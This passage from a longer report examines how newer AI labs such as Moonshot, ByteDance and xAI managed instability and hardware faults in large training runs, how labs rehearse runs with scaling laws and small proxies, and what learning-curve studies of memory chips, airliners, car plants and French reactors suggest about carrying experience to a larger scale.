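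According to *Kimi K2*, the problem first appeared in a medium-sized model with 53 billion parameters, whose scores soon passed 1,000 under plain Muon. In the full run, the highest scores quickly rose to 100 and stayed there for about 30% of the steps, then fell to a normal range without further adjustment. Moonshot did not train the full model without QK-Clip, so the evidence that the method prevented spikes is indirect.

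Moonshot based much of Kimi K2's design on DeepSeek-V3. Both models have 61 layers, use the same attention mechanism and send each token to eight experts. Moonshot increased the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads, after testing each change in controlled experiments. Keeping the original number of heads would have lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but in one test with long texts it increased the computing needed to run the model by 83%. If the analysts' account of Behemoth is right, Meta skipped this kind of test.

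Copying DeepSeek's design also created a problem for Moonshot. Labs already had a method for keeping attention scores small, which rescales the queries and keys before multiplying them. It doesn't work with DeepSeek's attention mechanism, which saves memory by never storing the keys in full when the model runs, so Moonshot had to invent its own method.

Whether a run had "no spikes" also depends on the definition of a spike. Moonshot published an unsmoothed chart of the loss at every step except the very beginning. *EnergyCal* (2026), a paper on preventing loss spikes with Muon and similar optimizers, detects spikes by comparing each step's loss with the median of the previous 101. According to the paper, this method can miss a loss that stays high. The paper appeared in October 2026, more than a year after Kimi K2, so researchers evidently don't consider the problem solved.

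### ByteDance's two systems

DeepSeek-V3's cluster was small enough that hardware failures were a minor problem. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained on five times as many GPUs. It had long operated large clusters, but these were shared among many jobs, and its earlier models each needed at most hundreds of GPUs. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes ByteDance's first system for running one job on more than 10,000 GPUs.

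ByteDance built its training software on Megatron-LM, which is free and public. On 12,288 GPUs, Megatron-LM used 41.2% of the chips' peak speed, and ByteDance's improvements raised this to 55.2%. Megatron-LM alone was therefore about three quarters as fast as ByteDance's improved version.

The standard software for connecting GPUs took more than 17 minutes to start a job on 2,048 GPUs, partly because every process had to report to a single program that handled one request at a time. ByteDance replaced that program. Meta's engineers later hit the same kind of bottleneck on a larger cluster and built a different solution.

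Other problems also recurred after they had been published. Jiang and colleagues at ByteDance found that training slowed over time because Python's automatic memory clean-up interrupted different machines at different moments. Microsoft's engineers traced the same fault on their new chips more than a year after ByteDance described it.

In one production run of several weeks, ByteDance restarted training more than 100 times. Its software detected and fixed over 90% of the faults automatically. Finding a fault took less than 10 minutes on average, and the job then needed up to 15 minutes to get back to where it had been. Effective training time was over 90% of the total.

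A second system, ByteRobust, did better on a newer generation of NVIDIA chips. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports effective training time of up to 97% on 9,600 GPUs and lists the incidents ByteRobust resolved in two jobs. The last row is a calculation that assumes each job used all 1,200 servers throughout.

| | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
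|---|---|---|
| Length of job | three months | one month |
| Faults fixed by removing servers | 143 | 80 |
| Faults fixed by returning to older code | 12 | 14 |
| Planned stops to change code or data | 20 | 31 |
| Faults per 1,000 servers a day | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Both rates are below Llama 3's 3.8, and the dense model's rate is also below the 2.3 of Meta's later job, though the companies may not count the same events. Evidently, a late entrant could run a cluster of this size about as reliably as Meta.

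ByteDance achieved this partly by removing suspect servers before finding the exact cause of a failure. When a job hangs and the faulty machine isn't obvious, the system removes a group of eight servers, though typically only one or two are broken. It keeps tested spares ready, so the job can restart while engineers examine the removed servers. Deng and colleagues describe another ByteDance tool, in use since October 2024, that detected 90% of communication problems within 15 seconds.

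Numerical errors remained difficult. When the loss became "not a number", recovery took 71 minutes on average, compared with a minute and a half for a typical GPU error. One case of silent data corruption took more than eight hours of stress tests to trace. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool finds only about 70% of such faults in ByteDance's clusters.

ByteDance's own code also kept causing trouble, despite mature hardware and good recovery software. In a month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, it caused 41 of 62 crashes in which a program tried to access the wrong part of memory. Returning to older code fixed faults three and a half times as often in the mixture-of-experts job as in the dense one. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the many custom changes that a mixture of experts needs, whereas other labs have already optimised the training of dense models. Effective training time also dipped late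 in both jobs, partly because the team was using a feature for long texts for the first time.

### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved to a very large cluster faster than the other late entrants. Musk launched the company in 2023, and by September 2024 he was claiming that its cluster, Colossus, had 100,000 GPUs in operation. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July.

These dates show that a new company can quickly acquire such a cluster and produce models, but not how well the cluster worked. Wan and colleagues mention it in a single sentence, as an example of how large clusters have become, and give no failure rate.

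A run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 80 minutes at the fault rate of ByteDance's dense job, and every nine minutes at OPT's. If each stop lost 10 minutes, effective training time would be 88% at ByteDance's rate, and the run would make no progress at OPT's. xAI must therefore have had far fewer failures than OPT, recovered faster, or trained on only part of the cluster at a time. The release of Grok 3 is consistent with all three explanations.

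xAI's age also makes it look less experienced than it was. Its founding team included former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the company was new to large runs but some of its people were not. It is a poor test of whether a lab can do without experience.

### The runs that nobody describes

Suppose that 20 late entrants each attempt a large run and publish a paper only if it goes well. Whether 18 succeed or only five, readers see only accounts of smooth training, so they can't infer from the papers how often newcomers fail.

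Labs do seem to select what they report in this way. Jiang and colleagues observed in 2024 that technical reports mostly compared models' performance and left out how the training systems worked. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), about a family of open models, says that teams release complete logbooks only "on rare occasions" and gives OPT's as its example. DeepSeek has described its successful run on NVIDIA chips in detail, but its reported failure on Huawei chips became public through the press. Meta has never explained what went wrong with Behemoth.

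Labs also choose which numbers to publish from a good run. ByteDance's 97% is its peak effective training time, and DeepSeek's statement about loss spikes covers only irrecoverable ones. OPT looks worse than V3 partly because Meta counted and published its restarts. A full logbook of V3 might contain many of the same entries.

DeepSeek and Moonshot show that a lab can train a strong model without a long history of running the world's largest clusters. Both released their models for anyone to download, so outsiders can check that the runs produced good results, though not how smoothly the training went.

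### What helps a copier, and at which scale

The late entrants had several advantages that Meta lacked in 2021, but some of them disappear when a lab moves beyond the scale that others have reached.

The simplest advantage is the size of the run. Kimi K2 took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3, and both used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3 405B. Both took far more compute than OPT, but other labs had already trained at that scale. A lab loses this advantage once it tries to match the leaders' scale.

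Better number formats also made training easier. Moonshot stored Kimi K2's parameters in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers almost the same range as 32-bit numbers but with fewer digits. BF16 keeps very small gradients from becoming zero, so a lab doesn't need the scale factor that kept collapsing in OPT. Moonshot also added up its gradients in 32-bit numbers, which avoids the error described in the rumour about GPT-4. Both choices help at any scale, and a newcomer can easily learn them.

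Mature hardware helps as long as a lab can keep buying the same chip. Larger clusters often use a new generation of chips, and then leading labs and the labs following them both have to learn its faults. Even a familiar chip can be unreliable in a new installation. The Salamandra team thought faulty GPUs were more likely because its training cluster was brand new.

Recovery tools keep much of their value as clusters grow. Restarting a job after a code change normally took ByteDance 454 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and 768 seconds on 16,384. With its ByteRobust system, it took 46 and 65 seconds respectively. But these tests stopped at 16,384 GPUs. Meta found one connection fault that appeared only above 64,000 GPUs, and no tool from a smaller cluster would have been designed to handle it.

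Hiring may matter more, but these papers don't list where their engineers worked before, so hiring can't be separated from the other explanations. Someone who has run a large job knows which signals to take seriously, which helps with both familiar and unfamiliar faults. When the scale isn't new, they can often recognise the fault itself too. OpenAI staff's estimate that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4 depends on both kinds of knowledge and on the company's code.

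Published designs are most reliable near the scale at which someone has tested them. A lab that copies a design also knows that it can work, which Selsam considered a great help in itself. But Moonshot needed a new remedy once it combined DeepSeek's design with a different optimizer. DeepSeek's own next model, V4-Pro, used about three times as much compute as V3 and had loss spikes, which DeepSeek's experience with V3 had not prevented. DeepSeek had changed the design as well as the size, so either could have caused the spikes.

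## How far trouble can be found before the full run

A lab with little experience at the next scale can partly compensate by rehearsing the run. Engineers can train smaller models, use fewer chips, stop after fewer steps or simulate the hardware. Each rehearsal saves money by shrinking or simulating part of the real run, so it can miss faults that depend on that part.

### Forecasting the loss

Before GPT-4, OpenAI trained much smaller models with the same methods and fitted a scaling law to their results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula as

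loss = a × C^b + c

where C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is a floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the lab used. None of the smaller models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any results from it, and reported that the forecast matched the final loss closely.

If a medium-sized model's loss lies above a curve like this, engineers can look for the mistake before the main run starts. But they can't tell from the curve what the mistake is, and they can't use it to detect a bad choice that all the models share. If every model in the series used chunked attention, for example, the forecast for the largest could be accurate even though a better design would have reached a lower loss.

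Abilities are harder to forecast than loss. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On the Hindsight Neglect test, accuracy had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

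Small uncertainties can also become large when a lab extends its curve by a factor of 10,000. Consider two invented laws, with compute measured in multiples of the smallest run:

- **Law A:** loss = 1.5 + 1.5 × C^−0.1
- **Law B:** loss = 1.0 + 2.0 × C^−0.0704

| Compute | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.88 | 1.76 |

A lab whose small runs cover only the first three rows could hardly tell the laws apart. Their forecasts differ by 0.12 in the last row, and if law A is correct, the lab would need more than 40 times as much compute to reach law B's forecast. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also describes how each further tenfold increase in compute widens the range of plausible forecasts, and how uncertainty about the floor widens it more.

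In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in real models. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, and the predictions held up to 268 million, which takes about 60 times the compute of the largest fitted model if the data grow in proportion to model size. When they repeated the fit with different samples of training runs, the curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. They also had to tune the small models far more than usual. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

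Even a 1% error in predicted loss matters, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Under the illustrative law used for GPT-4.5, lowering loss by 1% takes about 22% more compute. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to low-compute runs and tested them on 112 high-compute ones. The widely used Chinchilla formula, which adds separate terms for model size and data, was off by 3.47% on runs that balanced the two well, equivalent to doubling the compute. The paper's own formula was off by 0.6% on average over all the runs, equivalent to about 13% more compute. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96% for models of up to 7 billion parameters, including some trained on new mixtures of data.

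Forecasts can be very good when the large run resembles the small ones. But if a lab changes its optimizer or its data between them, the large run may follow a different curve. Lourie and colleagues recommend their method only for changes to the model. If the data change too, two models with the same loss may have different abilities. Meta reportedly changed its data source during Behemoth's run, so a forecast made before the change would have had this problem.

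### Transferring settings from small models

A large run also needs a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and many other settings. Trying several values at full size would cost too much, so labs find the best values on small models and extrapolate to the large one. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) calls this practice hyperparameter transfer.

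A well-known rule for this is μP, short for maximal update parametrization. In a layer of width n, each output is the sum of n inputs, each multiplied by its own parameter. Common optimizers change every parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. If these changes all push the output in the same direction, it moves by about

n × learning rate × size of an input

At the same learning rate, the output of a layer eight times as wide would change eight times as much with each training step, so μP divides the learning rate by eight. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), for example, tunes a small image model with a width of 128 and settles on a learning rate of 0.0028. By this rule, the hidden layers of a model with a width of 1,024 would use 0.00035.

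*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that the researchers who introduced the method transferred settings from a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion, and that their search used only 7% as much compute as pretraining the larger model. But the calculation above covers only width, and a bigger run usually changes other things too. The same paper says the rule may not work for batch size, the length of training or changes to the model's design. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the best learning rate stayed the same across widths but fell as training got longer. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, the transferred settings worked well in models about as deep as the small one, but a deeper model learned poorly, apparently because its steps were too large.

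Researchers also question why μP works. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. They argue that after that, weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, keeps the changes in proportion. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise describes μP as effective mainly early in training unless engineers adjust the weight decay. If they get the weight decay wrong, a short trial run could end before problems appear.

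### Provoking instability in small models

A small model can train smoothly with settings that make a large one diverge. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by raising the learning rate in small models until training failed. They tried seven rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3, and reproduced two problems that other teams had met in large models.

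Researchers have reproduced two problems of large training runs in small models. The first was the runaway growth of attention scores that Moonshot later faced with Kimi K2. The usual remedy, rescaling the queries and keys, worked in small models too, and let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train at the highest learning rate tested. The second problem had appeared in Google's PaLM. Late in training, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens drifted to very negative values. The researchers reproduced this in a model with only 2.4 million parameters and prevented it with PaLM's remedy, a small penalty added to the loss.

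The researchers also predicted a failure. Every run whose highest attention score had passed 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the highest scores in models of different sizes and used it to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01 without the remedy. They trained that model, and it diverged, with a highest score close to the predicted one.

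Tracking such trends also revealed a problem that few people had documented. AdamW, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by its typical size plus a tiny constant, normally 0.00000001 (10⁻⁸), which prevents division by zero. If a gradient's typical size is g, the constant reduces the step to a fraction

g / (g + 10⁻⁸)

of what it should be. With g at 10⁻⁶, the step is 1% too small, which nobody would notice. With g at 10⁻⁸, it is half the intended size, and at 10⁻⁹ only 9%. Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrank as models grew, and that in their 4.8-billion-parameter model at the highest learning rate they had reached the size of the constant. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

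These experiments concern models that diverge slowly. They do not reproduce sudden loss spikes like those in PaLM's training, and they all use the same kind of text. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), Zhang, Garg and colleagues added random tokens to clean data and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. The noise made some of the models diverge, and the probability depended strongly on model size and on the type and amount of noise. A smooth small run is therefore weak evidence that the same data are safe for a large one.

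It is also unclear whether larger models are harder to tune. Wortsman and colleagues found that a badly chosen learning rate did more damage as models grew, even with the remedy for attention scores. Lourie and colleagues found that good settings became easier to find, with the share of combinations of settings that came close to the best result rising from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The first group averaged over a range that included very high learning rates, while the second counted only settings that worked well. Larger models may therefore tolerate small mistakes better but suffer more from large ones.

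### Meta's imitation of 100,000 GPUs

Training small models can't test the software that coordinates a very large cluster. Meta's engineers tested theirs by imitating the cluster on ordinary processors, which are much easier to get than GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that replaces the GPU parts of the training program with stand-ins. These often skip the calculation and pass on only the dimensions of the result, so the program can run through the steps of training with the full number of participants.

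The tool showed that replicas were slow to agree on which of them were healthy. With 100,000 simulated GPUs, this took 9 seconds. If every 20-second step had to wait that long, the cluster would spend almost a third of its time waiting. Meta's engineers cut the delay to 0.7 seconds before the cluster was ready, and measured the same delay on real GPUs.

A second tool, which Si and colleagues describe, tests Meta's communication library. It runs the library's real code on imitations of the GPU and network software. Each server runs 32 processes, so 3,072 ordinary servers can stand in for about 98,000 GPUs. Meta's engineers used the tool to find the dropped connections that occur only above 64,000 GPUs.

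Neither imitation can reveal bugs in code that runs on the GPUs, and ordinary processors don't put the same load on a data centre's power supply as GPUs do. In a test on 98,000 real GPUs, the 45-second delay from Meta's power-smoothing system surprised the engineers.

### Faults that escape a small test

Some faults escape because they are rare, like OpenAI's torch.sum bug. If a fault has a probability p of appearing in each step, a test of n steps misses it with probability

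(1 − p)^n

As in the earlier example of that bug, the table assumes one crash per 1,000 steps on the full cluster and proportionally fewer on fewer chips.

| Chance of missing the fault | 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cluster | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| A tenth of the chips | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| A hundredth of the chips | 99% | 97% | 90% |

For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, a lab needs about 3,000 steps on the full cluster or 300,000 on a hundredth of it. At 20 seconds a step, that takes 17 hours on the full cluster or 69 days on the smaller one. Both tests use the same number of chip-hours, which is one argument for very large de-risking runs such as OpenAI's.

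Other faults can't appear at all below a certain size. One example is the FP16 rounding error from the rumour about GPT-4. Suppose each chip contributes 1 and the software adds the contributions one at a time:

| Chips | Correct total | FP16 total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| 16,384 | 16,384 | 2,048 |

A rehearsal on 1,000 chips would miss the fault however long it lasted, because the software would still add correctly at that scale. But an engineer could find the fault on a single chip by making it add 16,384 numbers, since the error depends on how many numbers the software adds, not on where they come from. Meta's imitation works for a similar reason: it keeps the number of participants and leaves out the calculations. Tests like these take little computing power, but someone first has to suspect what might go wrong.

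### Is there a short list of failures?

In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, Dwarkesh Patel reports that an unnamed person he spoke to expected each new scale to bring new faults. If runs instead always fail in the same few ways, a lab could write a test for each and expect little trouble afterwards. Patel compares this idea to the claim that people die of old age in about five ways, so curing those five diseases would nearly solve the problem.

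One argument for a short list is that the same faults keep returning. ByteDance and then Meta had to fix slow start-up. Jiang and colleagues cut ByteDance's start-up time to under 5 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and under 30 seconds on more than 10,000. Oversized attention scores caused problems in a Google image model with 22 billion parameters and later appeared in Kimi K2, which has a trillion.

Patel's own examples also fall into two groups. Some let a model use information from later tokens, as expert choice does. The others introduce a bias, an error that is always in the same direction. If 10,000 errors each have size 1, random ones typically add up to about 100, while biased ones add up to 10,000. A lab that knows this can look for bias wherever it adds up many numbers.

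A familiar kind of fault can still be hard to find, especially when several choices combine to cause it. A lab that makes 20 changes has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, too many to test one by one. *Numbat* (2026) describes such a fault in a small machine-learning system built from scratch. The parameters' starting values worsened a problem with where the software switched to shorter numbers, and the scale factor that protects small gradients then collapsed, as it had in OPT. Each choice looked reasonable by itself. Training stalled at about a fifth of the target score for a day and a half before anyone noticed, because nothing crashed and the loss kept falling. With 32-bit numbers, the same program recovered within seven steps, which hid the problem.

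Techniques can also stop working as models grow. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes one that worked in models with fewer than a billion parameters, but training with it diverged in a model with 120 billion. The developers tried several remedies, then removed it before pretraining began. They advise testing every such technique again at the target size, which costs less than restarting a failed run.

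Google's Gemini engineers and OpenAI's Tootoonchian are among the practitioners who have said publicly that larger runs bring new faults or need new solutions. Si and colleagues concluded in 2025 that starting a job on about 100,000 GPUs required "fundamental architectural changes rather than incremental optimizations". All of them were also using new hardware or software, so size may not have caused every problem they met.

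Meta's two lists of interruptions allow a rough check. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, PCIe faults, operating system faults and unexplained reboots together caused 29% of interruptions. Counting all three as new leaves 71% of interruptions in familiar categories, and counting only PCIe faults as new leaves 82%. But a familiar category such as "software bug" can contain a bug nobody has seen before, and the count doesn't reflect how hard each fault was to find. Numerical errors, which could take days to trace, caused only 5.5% of interruptions.

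The list of categories does seem short, and a lab that knows the categories should diagnose faults faster and write better tests. But the evidence still favours Patel's source on the practical question, because engineers at each new scale have met specific faults that their earlier tests missed.

### Can AI systems find the faults?

AI systems might shorten the search. Microsoft already uses a language model to diagnose unfamiliar hardware faults on its new chips, while Meta's tool for the same purpose uses fixed rules. Si and colleagues describe how Meta's tool traced repeated restarts of a job on 8,000 GPUs to a faulty network card, and a hang in another job to a bug in a developer's code. These jobs failed visibly, so they are not evidence that an AI system can find a silent numerical error or a poor design choice.

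Patel's source doubted that AI would soon fully automate the related task of writing kernels, the small programs that run on GPUs. NVIDIA's engineers, whom he considered the best in the world, had needed a long time to optimise kernels for its Blackwell chips. Patel's notes also include the opposing view, that AI systems can learn this work quickly because anyone can measure how fast a kernel runs.

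A fix for a rare fault is much harder to check. By the calculation above, confirming a fix for a bug that appears once in a thousand steps takes about 17 hours on the full cluster. An AI system that proposed ten fixes would need about a week of the cluster's time to test them all, unless it could first reproduce the fault on a few chips.

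## What other industries found when the product changed

Published records of AI training runs are too few to show how much of a lab's experience carries over after a jump in scale. Economists have studied the same question in industries with better records, including memory chips, airliners, cars and nuclear reactors. Their estimates of how much experience carries over range from none to about 70%.

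### A learning curve for two products

On an ordinary learning curve, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. A second term can allow for a change of product:

unit cost = a × (E + k × F)^(−b)

E is the number of units of the new product the firm has made, including the current one, and F is the number of units of the old product it has made. The carry-over, k, is between 0 and 1. The cost of the first unit for a firm with no experience is *a*, and *b* sets how quickly costs fall. If costs fall by 20% each time experience doubles, *b* is about 0.32.

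Suppose a firm has made 1,000 units of the old product and now starts on the new one. The table gives its costs as a percentage of a.

| Carry-over (k) | First new unit | Hundredth new unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 18% |
| 0 | 100% | 23% |

Losing 70% of its experience raises the firm's cost from 11% to 16% of its starting level, so it keeps 94% of its savings. A firm learns far more from its first few units than from its last few hundred, so it can lose most of its experience (a low k) and suffer only a small setback. In the earlier example, the lab's failure rate rose from 2 to 3 on a larger cluster instead of returning to 6, so the lab kept three quarters of its improvement. On a 20% learning curve, that corresponds to a k of only about 0.25.

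### Seven generations of memory chips

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) covers 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, from 1974 to 1992. Each generation held four times as much data as the one before. Chipmakers learn largely by reducing waste. As much as 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, and experience can bring this below 10%.

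The firms' costs were secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. They assumed that a firm with a larger share of the market has lower costs, according to the formula

cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

The 1.8 means a 1% cut in price raises total sales by about 1.8%. If a chip sells for $10, a firm with 18% of the market has a cost of $9, and one with 36% has a cost of $8. These costs are net of the future savings each firm expects from the experience it gains. Using 1.4 or 2.2 instead of 1.8 hardly changed the average learning rate, which was about 20% per doubling.

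They then estimated k for each new chip:

| New chip | Previous chip | Carry-over (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 4K | 0.36 |
| 16K, 5-volt version | 16K | about 0 |
| 64K | 16K | 0.31, but uncertain |
| 256K | 64K | about 0 |
| 1M | 256K | 0.13 |
| 4M | 1M | about 0 |
| 16M | 4M | about 0 |

The estimate for the 64K chip is so imprecise that the true value could be zero or 0.7. Even the two clearer results depend on how fast the firms learned afterwards, because the same fall in costs can come from much carried-over experience and fast learning, or from little carried-over experience and slower learning. When Irwin and Klenow added k to the formula, the learning rate implied by their coefficients rose from 29% to 44% per doubling for the 16K chip and from 18% to 35% for the 1M chip.

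The history of the DRAM industry also suggests that little experience carried over from one chip generation to the next. Seven firms entered the market with the 64K chip without having made the 16K, while five others left.

Firms also learned from each other. A firm learned about a third as much from a chip another company made as from one it made itself, and whether the other company was in the same country made no clear difference. Since the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, most of a firm's total experience came from others. By the formula above, a newcomer that has made nothing itself, in an industry that has made 1,000 units, starts at about 16% of the inexperienced firm's cost. A firm that made all 1,000 itself would be at 11%. If k is zero for the next generation, both firms start it at the same cost.

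The study can't show how knowledge spread. Engineers may have changed employers, or firms may have traded information or worked together. The route matters a great deal for a late entrant in AI, because a published method is free but an experienced engineer can be very expensive.

Other kinds of chip may behave differently. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found "pervasive" learning across generations of EPROMs, chips that keep their data when the power is off. A firm can also lose experience when the product stays the same. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that some of what engineers learn while developing a manufacturing process applies only where they developed it, so a firm loses it when it moves the process elsewhere. The paper also treats learning as the result of deliberate work to improve production, not as a by-product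 of volume.

### Lockheed's L-1011

Lockheed's records allowed a more direct measurement. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, used per-aircraft labour hours for 238 of the 250 L-1011 airliners that the company built between 1970 and 1984. The figures exclude materials and parts that subcontractors made, such as the wings.

The hours needed per plane fell to about a sixth of the first plane's total by the 112th plane, then rose. An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes well but can't explain the rise.

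Demand for airliners was volatile, so Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and the company laid off workers in the bad years. In 1978 it also began to build the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, in the same plants as the older versions.

Benkard therefore estimated two kinds of loss:

- **Forgetting.** Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience each month, so 61% of what it had at the start of a year was left at the end.
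- **Incomplete carry-over.** A plane of one version counted for only 0.70 of a plane when Lockheed built the other, so k was 0.70.

With this k and the steeper learning curve he found after allowing for forgetting, the first -500 needed about 25% more labour than another plane of the older type would have. Building equal numbers of both versions would keep the labour for each about 11% higher than building only one version.

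The estimate of k has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, and alternative versions of the model gave 0.73 to 0.79. The loss from forgetting is also hard to separate from the loss from changing products, because Lockheed introduced the -500 while forgetting was already pushing up its labour hours. When Benkard assumed full carry-over, he estimated faster forgetting, with only 55% of experience surviving a year.

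A k of 0.70 is high compared with the results for memory chips, but the change was also small. Both versions were variants of one aircraft, built by the same workforce in the same plants. Benkard considers 0.70 an upper limit for carry-over between two different aircraft.

Forgetting may matter more for AI labs, which train their largest models infrequently. In one of his calculations, building 40 planes a year instead of 20 cut the average labour per plane by 13%, because Lockheed had less time to forget between planes. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 almost two years after GPT-4. At Lockheed's rate, a firm would keep only 38% of its experience after two years without practice. OpenAI carried out other training runs in that time, so its loss was probably smaller. But its staff would have had little practice at skills that only a full-scale run exercises, such as tracing a rare fault across a whole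 cluster.

### Where a car plant keeps its knowledge

At Lockheed, much of the experience left with the workers. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) found a different pattern in detailed data from a major car maker's assembly plant, reported in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*. Workers were important in acquiring knowledge at the hundreds of processes along the production line, but most of that knowledge did not stay with them. The economists consider this consistent with the systems the plant used to measure and improve productivity.

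For example, a worker may notice that a door seal keeps coming loose. If only that worker knows how to fit it properly, the plant loses that knowledge when the worker leaves, but if engineers change the fixture that holds the door, everyone who works there later benefits. Google's central training program and Microsoft's library of fault-detection rules preserve experience in a similar way.

The result shows where knowledge ends up in a plant, but it doesn't provide a value for k. Knowledge built into tools may survive a change of staff better than a change of product, because a new model can make the old fixtures useless.

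### French nuclear reactors

France built 58 pressurised-water reactors between the early 1970s and 2000. Conditions were unusually favourable, because one state-owned utility ordered standardised designs in large batches and regulations were stable. Even so, Grubler (2009) calculated in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones, after adjusting for inflation.

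The first reactors produced 900 megawatts, and later designs produced 1,300 and then 1,500. Planners expected larger reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt. But the building sites became more complex, and engineers had to fix problems caused by the design changes. Average construction time doubled from 63 months for the first six reactors to 126 for the last four.

Grubler attributes much of the rise to changes in design. The early reactors followed a tested American design, which French industry gradually modified. The last four used an entirely new French design, so, he says, no learning from earlier reactors carried over.

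Unlike construction costs, operating costs held steady from 1984, at about 0.13 francs per kilowatt-hour, even though operators increasingly had to vary output to match demand and repair design flaws that affected whole series of reactors. Operators repeated similar tasks every day, while the builders of the last reactors had to learn a new design and built only four reactors with it.

His cost figures are estimates. He had only the total construction spending for each year, not the cost of each reactor, so he had to assume how the spending on each reactor was spread over its construction. For example, if spending in one year was 30 billion francs and the work done across all sites amounted to 4 gigawatts, the estimated cost was 7,500 francs per kilowatt. He tried 24 combinations of data and assumptions, and found that costs rose overall by a factor of between 3 and 4.2. But these estimates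 can't show whether the builders became more efficient within a design.

Later research suggests that they did, at least for some reactor models. This is consistent with a rise in the overall cost. Suppose a builder completes two reactors of one design at costs of 100 and 90, then two of a more complex design at 150 and 135. The second reactor of each design costs 10% less than the first, but the average cost rises by half between designs, from 95 to 142.5, and yearly totals would show only that rise.

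Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, described France as a case of "negative learning by doing". The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power, objects in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* to the broader claim that nuclear power inherently has negative learning. It argues that there is little evidence from any other field that people get worse at a task by doing it more. The objection to the label is fair, but costs can rise without anyone getting worse at building reactors. In the formula, a more difficult reactor has a higher *a*. If *a* doubles, the cost of the next reactor doubles even when *k* is 1 and the builder has forgotten nothing.

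### How well the comparison fits AI training

The DRAM industry made hundreds of millions of chips and Lockheed built 250 planes, while a lab carries out only a few training runs at its largest scale. Suppose a lab has completed five runs at one scale, and its cost per run falls 20% each time its total number of runs doubles. The first run at the next scale would cost 56% of what it would cost a lab with no experience if all the experience from those five runs carried over, 74% if 30% of it did, and 100% if none did.

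Other factors can easily hide differences of this size. Upstage cut GPU time per token by 44% while tuning a single run, which is as much as the difference between no carry-over and full carry-over in this example.

Counting training runs may also be the wrong way to measure experience. During Llama 3's training, Meta's engineers could practise recovering from failures hundreds of times, but they could test only once whether the model's design worked at that size. Recovery is therefore more like factory work, where people improve by repeating a task, while choosing a design is more like building a reactor, which offers few chances to practise.

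The product changes more between training runs than it did at Lockheed. Meta changed several things at once between Llama 3 and Behemoth, and labs often change chips as well. Each change could have its own k, and the total cost of the new run isn't enough to estimate each k separately.

A lab's costs also depend on what it buys. A new chip could halve the cost of a calculation even if the lab had learned nothing. A lab that spends ten times as much on its next model also expects it to be better, whereas an L-1011 built in 1975 did much the same job as one built in 1972.

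Of the four studies, the French one applies best to training larger models. Like frontier training runs, the reactors were few, very large and repeatedly redesigned, and builders who succeeded with one design still had trouble with the next. The French programme did keep its operating costs steady, much as Meta and Google got better at keeping their clusters running while some of their models were disappointing.

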